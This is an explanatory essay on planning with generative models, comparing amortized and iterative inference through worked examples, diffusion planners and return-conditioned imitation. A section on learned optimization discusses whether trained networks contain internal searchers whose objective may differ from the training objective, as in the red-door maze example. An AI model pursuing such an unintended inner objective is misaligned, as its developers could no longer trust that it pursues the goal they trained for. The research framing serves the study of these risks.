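# Amortized and iterative inference in conditional samplers: where the search for a plan takes place

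## How can sampling from a generative model produce a plan?

A generative model is a statistical model that produces new examples resembling the data it learned from. The most familiar ones make pictures and text, but the same methods work on records of behaviour. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, trained one on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks, and it could generate new stacking sequences. Each sequence is a trajectory, which is a list of states (where the arm and the blocks are) and actions (what the arm does next). Because the model generates the trajectory before the arm carries it out, the trajectory is a plan.

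The user usually wants a particular outcome, such as the red block on top of the blue one, so a random stacking sequence is no help. A conditional sampler draws outputs from a generative model subject to a condition like this. An engineer can build one in two broad ways, by training a network to give a suitable trajectory directly or by writing a procedure that proposes trajectories, scores them against the goal and improves them while the user waits.

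### Prior, goal and posterior

A trajectory model assigns a probability to every trajectory. Writing τ for a trajectory with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, breaks that probability into a product over the time steps t:

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor covers the starting state. The second gives the probability of each action in each state, and the third describes how the world changes in response. So a trajectory can be improbable either because physics rules it out or because the people or programs that supplied the training data never behaved that way. The model learns this distribution over trajectories, called the prior, before it is given a goal.

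The goal enters through a second function, h(τ), which says how well a trajectory meets it:

p(τ | goal) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the two numbers for every trajectory, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over trajectories given the goal. For a strict goal, h is 1 for trajectories that reach it and 0 for the rest. When outcomes are partly random, h can be the probability of success. Janner and colleagues also allow h to include past observations, rewards or costs. Because h represents the goal and p represents knowledge of the world, one trained model can serve many tasks. Their model handled three block-stacking tasks with changes only to h.

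Suppose a model is trained on records of couriers who cross a town by one of three routes, and the goal is to arrive before noon.

| Route | Prior p(τ) | Chance of success h(τ) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The products add up to 0.26, which is the chance that a courier following old habits arrives in time. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the last column.

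The habitual route drops from first place to last. Route C has the best chance of success, but B ranks slightly above it because so few couriers in the records took C. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) makes the same point about robot control, where the "optimal" actions under this formula reflect the prior as well as the cost function. Honda's formula includes a temperature, a number that sets how much weight the score has relative to the prior. In the courier example, halving the temperature is the same as squaring h. The products become 0.007, 0.05 and 0.081, and C now ranks first with 59%.

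A plan drawn from the posterior can still fail. Someone who draws a route from the last column and follows it arrives in time with a probability of about 0.53, which is twice as high as with habit but much lower than with always taking C. Whether that matters depends on what one wants from the distribution. Classical planners look for the one trajectory that minimizes their objective function. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) shows that this is also the most probable trajectory if the prior is uniform. Sampling methods keep the spread of good trajectories, which is useful when there are several decent ways round an obstacle.

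### Two ways to draw from the same posterior

The easy way to use the last column is to store it. A trained table holds 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35, and each request takes one random number and one lookup, without trying out any routes.

The other way, rejection sampling, needs no table. The sampler draws a route from the prior, simulates the trip, and keeps the route if the courier arrives before noon. Otherwise it draws again. Route A comes up in 70% of tries, and the courier arrives before noon in a tenth of those, so 7% of all tries end with A kept. The figure is 10% for B and 9% for C. The kept routes therefore occur in the ratio 7 : 10 : 9, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Each try has a 0.26 chance of success, so a plan takes 1/0.26, or about 3.8, tries on average.

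At 3.8 tries per plan, hardly anyone would bother with the table. Suppose instead that one try in a million succeeds. A robot that faces twenty junctions in a row, with one right turn out of two at each, has about that chance if it turns at random. Rejection sampling then needs a million tries on average, and one request in twenty needs more than about three million. At a thousand simulated trips a second, the average plan takes about 17 minutes. Honda describes the same problem in "random shooting", which samples many control sequences and keeps the best one. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities to choose.

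A robot can search less blindly if a wrong turn shows up at once. It can then settle each junction before going on to the next, at two tries apiece, so forty tries replace a million. Garrett and colleagues do something similar with a population of partial plans. Their program extends every plan by one step and weights each by its cost so far. When a few plans carry most of the weight, it replaces the bad ones with copies of the good ones. In navigation tests with 28 planning points, this copying cut the collision rate by 30%. A better source of proposals helped far more on a harder task, in which a real robot had to push a block into position without grasping it. Success rose from 10% to 90% when a purpose-written program replaced random perturbations as the source of candidates. In their formulation the proposals come from the prior, so this change moved part of the work of finding a plan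 from the search to the distribution it starts from.

The other remedy is to do the work beforehand. Statisticians call this amortized inference, after the accounting practice of spreading an initial cost over time. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives a toy example in which the task is to find, for every value of X, the δ that minimizes a certain function. One could run an optimizer for each X, or work out once that the answer is always δ = X² and never optimize again. When no such formula is known, a trained network takes its place. The opposite approach, iterative inference, computes each answer by repeatedly improving one or more candidates.

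Whether amortized or iterative inference takes less computation overall depends mostly on the number of queries, where a query is one particular problem, such as one start and one goal. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues give the example of a NASA satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide. Sometimes a few queries are enough to make amortization worthwhile. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) reports that training FASTER, a network that infers the properties of an atmosphere from observations, took roughly as much computation as a single run of the standard method. The trained network then answers each query in milliseconds, so it saves computation from the second query onward.

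Doing the search in advance has two drawbacks. First, the *FASTER* network is reliable only for data that its training simulator could plausibly have produced, whereas the slow method starts from scratch every time. The courier table has a cruder version of the same weakness. If the deadline moves to eleven o'clock, its numbers are wrong, while the rejection sampler needs only the new deadline. Second, someone still has to do the search or find demonstrations from a person or program that already knows how to succeed. Collecting a thousand successful examples by blind trial, at odds of one in a million, takes about a billion tries.

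### From noise to a trajectory

A 32-step trajectory of a simulated walking robot is an array of several hundred numbers, and there are too many possible arrays to list in a table. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models generate such arrays by removing noise. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares the array to an image, with time along its width and the states and actions along its height.

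The flow version is the simpler to describe. Following the recipe in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), training takes a real trajectory τ, an array ε of pure random noise and a random number u between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

τᵤ = (1 − u) ε + u τ

A network called the denoiser takes the mixture and u as input and predicts τ − ε, the direction from the noise to the real trajectory. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over many such mixtures.

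To generate a new trajectory, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise. It then runs the denoiser N times, each time moving the array by 1/N of the predicted direction. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives this procedure in a few lines. Each run of the denoiser is one function evaluation, the usual unit of sampling compute. Diffusion models typically predict the noise instead of the direction, but *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) treats the two approaches as equivalent under some technical conditions.

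The sampler takes many small steps instead of one big one because many different trajectories could lie behind the same noisy array, and the denoiser can at best predict the average direction over all of them. Suppose half of the training trajectories pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. At the start the array is pure noise and contains no information about which side to take, so one full step would land on the average of all the trajectories, which runs straight into the pillar. With small steps, the array begins to shift toward one side, fewer trajectories remain compatible with it, and the later predictions lead round the pillar.

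Denoising steps are separate from the time steps of the plan. *Diffuser*, the system of Janner and colleagues, used 20 denoising steps to make a 32-step plan for a walking robot. Each denoising step revises all 32 moves together, and even the last move is in the array, as noise, before denoising starts. Janner and colleagues chose this design because the early part of a plan depends on the later part. For example, which way to turn at a door depends on where one is going. After denoising, the robot carries out only the first action, then plans again from its new position.

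The plain loop revises a single array over its 20 runs, so it doesn't produce 20 candidate plans to compare. *Diffuser* becomes a conditional sampler only when the sampling depends on the goal, for instance when each step also shifts the array towards higher reward.

All these runs take time, and *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* identifies slowness as the drawback of diffusion planners compared with models that generate in one pass. But the extra runs may help. In *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026), diffusion gave more reliable action proposals than a conditional variational autoencoder, an older type of model that generates in a single pass. The autoencoder predicted the near future about as well, with much less computation per query.

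### Where the idea comes from

The idea that planning is a kind of probabilistic inference predates these denoisers. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, trace its origins to artificial intelligence research in the 1980s. Attias (2003) gave an early explicit version in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treating actions as hidden variables with their own prior and computing their posterior given that the goal is reached within a set number of steps.

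In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that somebody has to fix that number of steps arbitrarily, and that the most probable action sequence need not be the one with the highest expected reward. They therefore treated the number of steps as unknown too, with larger numbers less probable. They proved that the probability of receiving a reward is then proportional to the expected return, with later rewards discounted, so a policy that maximizes this probability also solves the ordinary planning problem.

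Botvinick and Toussaint, writing for cognitive scientists, describe two ways an agent can plan with a model of the future. It can sample possible futures and look for a rewarding one, which amounts to a tree search, or it can assume that the reward will come and infer backwards which actions make that assumption most plausible.

In the version that most later work uses, Levine attaches to each time step an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", whose probability of being "yes" is the exponential of the reward at that step. Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives h(τ) = exp(total reward). Janner and colleagues took their h for reward-seeking plans from this formulation.

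When rewards depend on luck, this choice of h can favor a gamble with a lower average reward. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, uses a one-step choice to show that such conditioning averages the exponential of the reward instead of the reward itself. A guaranteed reward of 1 gets a weight of about 2.7. A 30% chance of a reward of 3, and otherwise nothing, averages only 0.9 but gets a weight of about 6.7, so the posterior prefers the gamble. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different computations, and that the usual ones are adequate only where there is little randomness.

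This leaves open how a system should compute the posterior. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) proposed classifying learning algorithms by that choice, which might also matter to an observer. Someone who sees only the couriers' routes, 27% A, 38% B and 35% C, cannot tell whether they came from the table or from the sampler, which tried routes and discarded most of them. The table stores the result of comparisons made before the request arrived, while the sampler compares routes again for each request. A large network that returns a plan in one run might be a very good table, or it might compare alternatives within its activations. The open question is where the search takes place when a system turns a goal into a good plan.

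## What would count as a planner inside the weights?

Behavior alone can't distinguish the courier table from the rejection sampler, so a test for a planner inside a network has to look at how the network arrives at its plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known criterion of this kind. It calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

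Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that fails the test. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did. The courier table fails for the same reason, and they rule out any tabular model that learns a separate answer for each input. The rejection sampler passes if the whole program counts as the system, because it tries routes and checks each against a deadline written into its code.

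Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also searches, there are two optimizers, and their objectives may differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so training could leave either objective in the network. An experimenter looking for an internal score therefore can't assume it will match the one used in training.

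The people who proposed this definition concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so it is hard to say whether a given model is one. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post on the same problem, uses a thermostat to show how little "search" can mean, since one could describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". It seems more useful to ask how many alternatives a network compares, and how much the comparison affects its output, than to argue about the label.

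Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce a searcher at all. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each needing a different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) of them on a network that does x bits of search for itself whenever it runs. The rest goes into tuning the answers directly, spread over all N variants. Each variant then gets

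(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With two variants the best choice is x = 1, which gives 50.5 bits against 50 with no internal search, so it is hardly worth the trouble. With twenty variants the best choice is x = 10, and the total doubles from 5 bits to 10.

The paper calls this a toy model, but it suggests where to look for internal search. Varied tasks favor internal search, while a tight limit on running time favors doing the computation during training. A hard-coded search outside the network also reduces the benefit of searching inside it. A policy that must solve a new maze in a single run would therefore benefit greatly from internal search but has very little time for it.

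### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, drew a related distinction. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of problems and their solutions, and afterwards only evaluates that function. For a query x and a candidate plan τ, the two objectives are:

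Direct: τ*(x) = argmin over τ of L(τ, x)

Amortized: φ* = argmin over φ of E[ ℓ(τ*, f_φ(x)) ], after which the answer to x is f_φ*(x)

Here "argmin" means the choice that makes the expression smallest, and L measures how bad a plan is for the query, for example how late the courier arrives. The network f has weights φ, E is an average over the dataset, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the stored solution τ*. Millidge wrote his versions for a Bayesian problem in which the unknowns are the parameters of a posterior. The simpler pair above follows a reader who found his notation confusing.

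The network in the second formula doesn't need to evaluate L, because L was already used to produce the solutions in the dataset. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best possible solution, while an amortized one only learns to model the solutions in its data perfectly. Direct optimization is close to iterative inference, except that it searches for the single best answer, while a sampler is meant to draw from the whole posterior.

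Millidge doubted that current networks contain powerful direct optimizers, because a forward pass (one run from input to output) has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the insistence on loops comes from graph search.

A network can search within a fixed-length pass by scoring many candidates in parallel and comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Twenty rounds are enough to find the best of about a million candidates, so depth is no great obstacle, but the network has to compute a million scores at once for the first round. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, notes that the layers of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) don't share weights, so a network that needs its scoring function at several depths has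 to learn it several times. A fixed-length pass therefore has room for short or well-pruned searches. This doesn't show that any network runs one, though *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network to the handling of alternative moves.

The objection about loops is weaker still for diffusion models. Millidge allows that an optimizer could form across several linked passes, as when a language model takes its own earlier output as input. A diffusion sampler links its passes by design, because each run of the denoiser takes the array produced by the previous run.

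The same reader thought that language models imitate goal-driven people so well that they must be doing something like search. Someone else answered that training on such a scale could instill heuristics that merely look goal-directed, and nobody can tell from behavior alone which explanation is right.

A second critic objected to Millidge's suggestion that amortized systems are safer because they only model a distribution, writing that "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". This is right as a point about algorithms. The courier table and the rejection sampler both model the posterior perfectly, but only the rejection sampler searches. The training objective defines which outputs are good, but not how the network produces them.

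But the slogan doesn't refute Millidge's claim about data. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The training text contains no such book, so a better model of that text would produce a better imitation of what people today would guess. As another reader noted, this is a real restriction, whatever one calls the modelling. It applies to a network to the extent that the network reproduces the distribution of its data. A network that scored new candidates against a goal might avoid it.

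The critic's other, more serious point is that a model produced by amortized training may itself do direct optimization. Millidge had granted this in a postscript, saying that for some problems the best way to give the right answer may be to solve the problem. "Amortized" therefore describes how a network is trained and called, while the definition of Hubinger and colleagues concerns what happens during the call. A policy that returns a plan in one run is amortized by construction, but it might also search during that run.

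### Who does the proposing, scoring and choosing?

According to *Searching for Search*, familiar search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow the set of candidates. These are the three operations to look for in a conditional sampler, where different parts of the system can perform them. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

A one-pass policy takes a start and a goal and returns a plan after a single run of the network.

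A conditional denoiser without a guide runs many times to produce a sample, taking the condition as an input each time. *Decision Diffuser* works this way. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as generating trajectories for a requested return (the total reward) without separately estimating value.

A guided denoiser works with a second function that scores the partly denoised plan. In *Diffuser*, this function predicts the plan's return, and its gradient shifts the plan at each denoising step.

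Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, put a tree search around the denoiser. In one experiment, they split a 500-step plan into five subplans. The search program picks a promising partial plan and has the denoiser add another subplan, with or without guidance. The denoiser then roughly fills in the rest, skipping most of its denoising steps, so that an evaluator can score a complete plan. The program adds the score to the record of every partial plan along that branch and starts the next round. After the last round, it takes the best branch.

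In the table, a question mark means that only an experiment can tell whether the network also performs the operation when it runs.

| Arrangement | Proposing alternatives | Scoring them | Choosing by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass policy | Training; network (?) | Training; network (?) | Training; network (?) |
| Conditional denoiser, no guide | Training; network (?) | Training; network (?) | Training; network (?) |
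| Guided denoiser | Network, one draft at a time | Outside guide; network (?) | Outside program, by small shifts; network (?) |
| Tree search around a denoiser | Network, when the program asks | Outside evaluator; network (?) | Outside program, by comparing branches; network (?) |

"Training" includes the work of whoever made the training data. If a person found the routes in the dataset by trial and error, that person proposed and chose them. The conditional denoiser's successive drafts don't count as alternatives, since they all revise one plan. When two routes are equally good, the initial random noise may determine which one is chosen, without any scoring.

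The guide chooses in a weaker sense than the tree does, because its gradient moves one plan towards a slightly better neighbor and never compares two finished plans. The last two rows have question marks because a search outside the network doesn't rule out another inside it. Those question marks matter less than the ones in the first two rows, since the network gains less from its own search when there is already one outside it.

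*Searching for Search* notes that people often search over constraints. Someone planning a long trip knows that it will involve a flight and an airport before settling the details. A network might likewise compare obstacles, or solutions to parts of the problem, without ever representing two complete plans. If so, an experimenter's failure to find complete plans would be weak evidence that the network doesn't search.

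Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set somewhat different conditions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They wrote these conditions for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit world model. An agent could meet them by repairing one bad plan without comparing it with another. The mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), also found in a Sokoban network, looks closer to performing all three operations, since it makes a winner-take-all choice between two paths.

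Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require less search but stronger causal evidence. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it both to produce the word and to write a context in which the word fits. They argue that reading a future word out of a language model's activations isn't enough, since a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but doesn't need a plan. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B forms a representation of "accountant", which leads it to write "an" instead of "a". When Hanna and Ameisen set such representations to zero, the model did worse at choosing "an".

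That is good evidence of a goal shaping an earlier step, but not that the model compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper", so by itself it can't fill in the scoring and choosing cells.

### Removing the outside parts

The most direct way to find out what the network contributes is a substitution test, in which the experimenter removes or replaces a component outside the network and measures how much planning ability is left.

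In the courier example, one system draws routes from habit and keeps those that succeed in a simulated trip. Its couriers arrive on time with probability 0.53. Without this filter, the probability falls to 0.26, the rate for habit alone, so the improvement came from the filter. In a second system, the network has already learned the posterior, and the same filter is applied to its routes. The probability is 0.71 with the filter and 0.53 without it, so the network itself produces better plans than habit does.

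The test shows that some ability is in the network, but that ability may still be a stored mapping, which would work without the filter just as well as an internal search would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look inside the network or give it problems that a stored mapping couldn't cover.

The reverse swap keeps the program fixed and changes the source of proposals, as in the block-pushing experiment of Garrett and colleagues. If a tree search did equally well with random subplans in place of the denoiser's, the denoiser would be contributing little more than speed.

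When a system fails after a component is removed, the result is harder to interpret than when it succeeds. A guide often steers the plan and is also the only part of the system that contains the goal. Without its guide, *Diffuser* samples ordinary behavior and has no information about which reward the user wants, so its failure to collect that reward doesn't show whether it can plan. A fairer test removes only the scoring and supplies the goal another way, for example by fixing the last state of the trajectory.

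A network trained alongside an outside search has a further handicap when tested alone. Suppose the search always tries ten proposals and picks the best. The network then does well to produce ten different routes, even if only one works. Run alone, it produces one of them at random and succeeds a tenth of the time. This success rate is a poor measure of what the network can represent, because in training the search chose among the routes. Similarly, a denoiser that has always worked on arrays already shifted by a guide may make errors on unshifted ones because they are unfamiliar.

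Retraining the network to work alone removes this handicap, but a network that plans well afterward may have acquired the ability during retraining. One of the replies to Millidge describes an example from language models. Developers can train a model against a reward model, a network that rates answers, so that a single answer is usually good. Or they can leave the model as it is, generate many answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Comparing the two methods shows how far training can replace search at run time, but little about what the model contained before that training.

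The experiment also needs to control for computation, because removing a search that calls the denoiser a hundred times removes ninety-nine of those calls. To test whether the scores mattered, the experimenter can keep all hundred calls and choose among the results at random.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) have come closest so far to such a test for diffusion planners, in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* They trained more than 6,000 models, then changed one component of their best system at a time. They compared three ways to favor high reward. In the first, the gradient of an outside guide steered the denoising. In the second, the denoiser received the desired reward as an input. In the third, the denoiser generated plans with no information about reward, and a separate critic picked the best finished one.

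The first two options performed about equally well, so a learned input could do roughly what the outside gradient did. Generating freely and selecting with the critic was best overall, and came slightly behind the second option only in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm completes several tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the data explain this exception. The maze datasets contained many near-optimal trajectories, so ordinary samples were often good and the critic only had to rank them highly, whereas most of the kitchen trajectories were mediocre.

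If that is right, much of the planning in the mazes happened before training, when the demonstrations were produced. But all three options keep some preference for high reward, so comparing them doesn't show how well the denoiser's plans would do without selection.

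## What does a network learn when it is trained to give a plan in one pass?

A one-pass policy answers every query with the same weights, whereas an optimizer that starts afresh each time can fit its answer to the query at hand. Write x for a query, p(τ | x) for the true posterior over plans and q for an approximation to it. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, sets the two problems side by side. In this notation they are:

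One query: λ*(x) = argmin over λ of D[ q_λ(τ) ‖ p(τ | x) ]

Many queries: φ* = argmin over φ of Eₓ { D[ q_φ(τ | x) ‖ p(τ | x) ] }

In the first line, λ stands for the parameters of a distribution fitted to one query. In the second, φ stands for the weights of a single network used for all queries, and Eₓ is an average over the training queries. D measures how far apart two distributions are. It is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when q and p are the same.

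Millidge's amortized formula needed a stored solution for every query, but this one doesn't. The posterior is the prior times h, divided by a constant that doesn't affect which q is best. A training program can therefore let the network propose plans, score them with p and h, and adjust the weights. The search then takes place during training.

The second formula allows a network with unlimited capacity to give each query its own best answer. As Dasgupta points out, sharing only matters when capacity is limited. How often a query comes up then affects how good its answer is.

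Suppose a robot should turn left with probability 0.2 in one query and 0.8 in another. The first query makes up 90% of training and the second 10%, and the network is so small that it gives the same number q for both. Least squares then minimizes

0.9 (q − 0.2)² + 0.1 (q − 0.8)²

The minimum is at the weighted average, q = 0.26. The error is 0.06 on the common query and 0.54 on the rare one, where the robot usually turns right when it should usually turn left. (Minimizing the average KL divergence instead gives q = 0.25.) If the frequencies were reversed, q would be 0.74 and the other query would have the larger error. An optimizer that fitted each query separately would make no error on either, whatever the frequencies.

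Amortized inference is older than diffusion planners. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) proposed algorithms for it in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, and Gershman and Goodman (2014) looked for signs of it in people in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. Their participants judged which officers in a military hierarchy had taken bribes. People's answers to an easier question correlated with their answers to a harder question that contained it (0.28), but only when the easier question came first. People were also faster when they had an earlier answer to reuse.

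At about the same time, Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, which uses a neural network for inference. The model generates an image from a short hidden code, and a second network, the encoder, takes an image and returns an approximate posterior over codes. Each image is a query, and the same encoder is used for every image in the dataset.

### The amortization gap

An encoder can give a poor answer for two quite different reasons. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated them by asking what the best possible answer would have been. Let q* be the distribution closest to the true posterior among all those that the network's output format can express. Then:

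D[q_φ ‖ p] = D[q* ‖ p] + ( D[q_φ ‖ p] − D[q* ‖ p] )

The first term on the right is the approximation gap, the error that would remain even after fitting the query individually. The term in parentheses is the amortization gap, the extra error from using shared weights. In the turning example, all of the error is amortization gap, since the network can output 0.2 or 0.8 but has to choose one number for both. The pillar example has an approximation gap, because a network that can only output a single bell-shaped cloud of paths can't express "left or right, but not through the middle", however well it is fitted.

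To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues set aside the encoder's output and optimized a separate distribution for each image until it stopped improving. They did this with a simple family of distributions and a more flexible one, training a model with each. The figures are in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits each.

| Images | Simple family: approximation | Simple family: amortization | Flexible family: approximation | Flexible family: amortization |
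|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs (simplified) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family had almost no approximation gap, but its amortization gap was larger than before. These images also came from the training set, so unfamiliar queries did not cause the encoder's errors. With the simple family, a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09.

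*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), however, argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalizes worse, and deliberately limits it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces part of the gap to architectures that average their observations, which discards information about how uncertain the answer should be. In its experiments, ten times as many observations shrank the gap about 6.5-fold with averaging and about 56-fold with a richer summary. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) provides a diagnostic that distinguishes a bad summary of the data from a bad inference drawn from a good summary.

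Current networks can handle many variants of a problem with only a modest loss of accuracy. *CogFormer* (2026) trained one network to handle many variants of a model of cognition. Its errors were within about 15% of those of a network trained for a single variant, and more simulated training data narrowed the gap.

None of these figures comes from a planner, so the sizes may be different for planners, but the definitions still apply. If the amortization gap is large, an optimizer working on the individual query could still find a better plan. We can't tell from a small gap whether the network uses a stored mapping or an internal search.

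### Errors that depend on the training queries

In some experiments on probability judgment, people give too little weight to prior probabilities, and in others they give too little weight to new evidence. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, explain these seemingly contradictory findings with an amortized network of limited capacity. Such a network gives too little weight to whichever source of information was less useful in the queries it was trained on.

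They tested this on 201 people. A wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, and a ball was drawn from that urn. Participants saw the odds on the wheel, the contents of both urns and the color of the ball, and guessed the urn. In practice rounds, one group had a lopsided wheel and two similar urns, so the wheel was the better clue. The other group had a nearly even wheel and two very different urns. Both groups then faced the same kinds of test rounds. Dasgupta's thesis reports the weight each group gave to each clue, where 1 is the correct weight, and the results for small networks trained on the same rounds.

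| Better clue in practice | People: wheel | People: ball | Networks: wheel | Networks: ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Ball | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The networks show the same pattern as people, but more strongly. In other simulations, a network with two hidden units (the numbers it computes between input and output) underreacted to both the prior and the evidence, while one with eight came close to the exact answer. Dasgupta then trained the two-unit network on queries in which the evidence was uninformative 90% of the time. After that, nearly all its answers fell between 27% and 73%, even when the true probability was close to 0 or 1.

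This suggests a behavioral test for planners. The experimenter trains two copies of a network on different mixtures of queries and gives both the same test problems. If the difference in their errors follows the difference in the mixtures, training has stored something in the weights that depends on which queries were common. A search that starts from scratch, with a fixed prior and a fixed score, would make the same errors with either mixture. The courier table and the rejection sampler were hard to tell apart earlier because both were exact, but networks rarely are.

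A positive result would indicate amortization, but it wouldn't rule out internal search. A network could search and also learn from experience which branches to skip, as a chess player does, and its oversights would then depend on its training too.

### Imitating what worked

Training against a score requires a way to evaluate new plans. Often only records of past behavior are available, and the standard approach is to imitate the behavior that succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up the idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded". The network is trained to predict the action taken in each state of the successful trajectories. With enough data and capacity, it learns the posterior probability of each action given success, without requiring an explanation of why the action worked. Developers of language models use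 the same method when they generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model on those.

In goal-conditioned imitation, the label is the state that a trajectory reached. A courier who set out for the market but ended up at the station has still demonstrated a way to the station. Relabeling the trip with its actual destination turns a failure into a usable example, and one network can learn from trips to every destination in the records. (A start and destination that never occurred together in the records are another matter.)

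Return-conditioned imitation uses the total reward as the label. Its best-known example is Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each step of a recorded trajectory, the network learns to predict the action from inputs that include the state and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. To use the trained network, someone enters a desired return, say 10. If the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 before the network predicts the next action.

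Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer in Decision Transformer with a small ordinary network that sees only the current state and the target. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this network matched the original on most of a standard set of simulated walking tasks with far fewer parameters, so conditioning on the return probably mattered rather than the transformer.

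Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. For a state s, an action a and a requested return g, it is:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the behavior in the records. The formula has the same form as the posterior in the courier example, with β as the prior and the probability of a return of exactly g as the score. So the network learns how often people took each action in cases where the return was g.

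The abstract of the Decision Transformer paper, as Russo quotes it, was more ambitious, stating that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this can be true under certain conditions. The requested return must occur in the data, from every starting state. The world must be nearly deterministic, and the target must go down by each reward received, as in the example above. If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

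ε (1/α + 2) H²

where α is the share of training trajectories with the requested return and ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a thousand has the requested return, the bound rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic world ε is zero and so is the shortfall. The user still has to know the best achievable return in order to ask for it.

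Even in a deterministic world, good examples can be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a small example with H steps, where only returns above H/2 indicate the right first move. The recorded behavior achieves such returns with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which for twenty steps is one trajectory in ten billion. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so it only needs data on each individual step. It can find a good route that no recorded trajectory followed, which return-conditioned imitation can't do in general.

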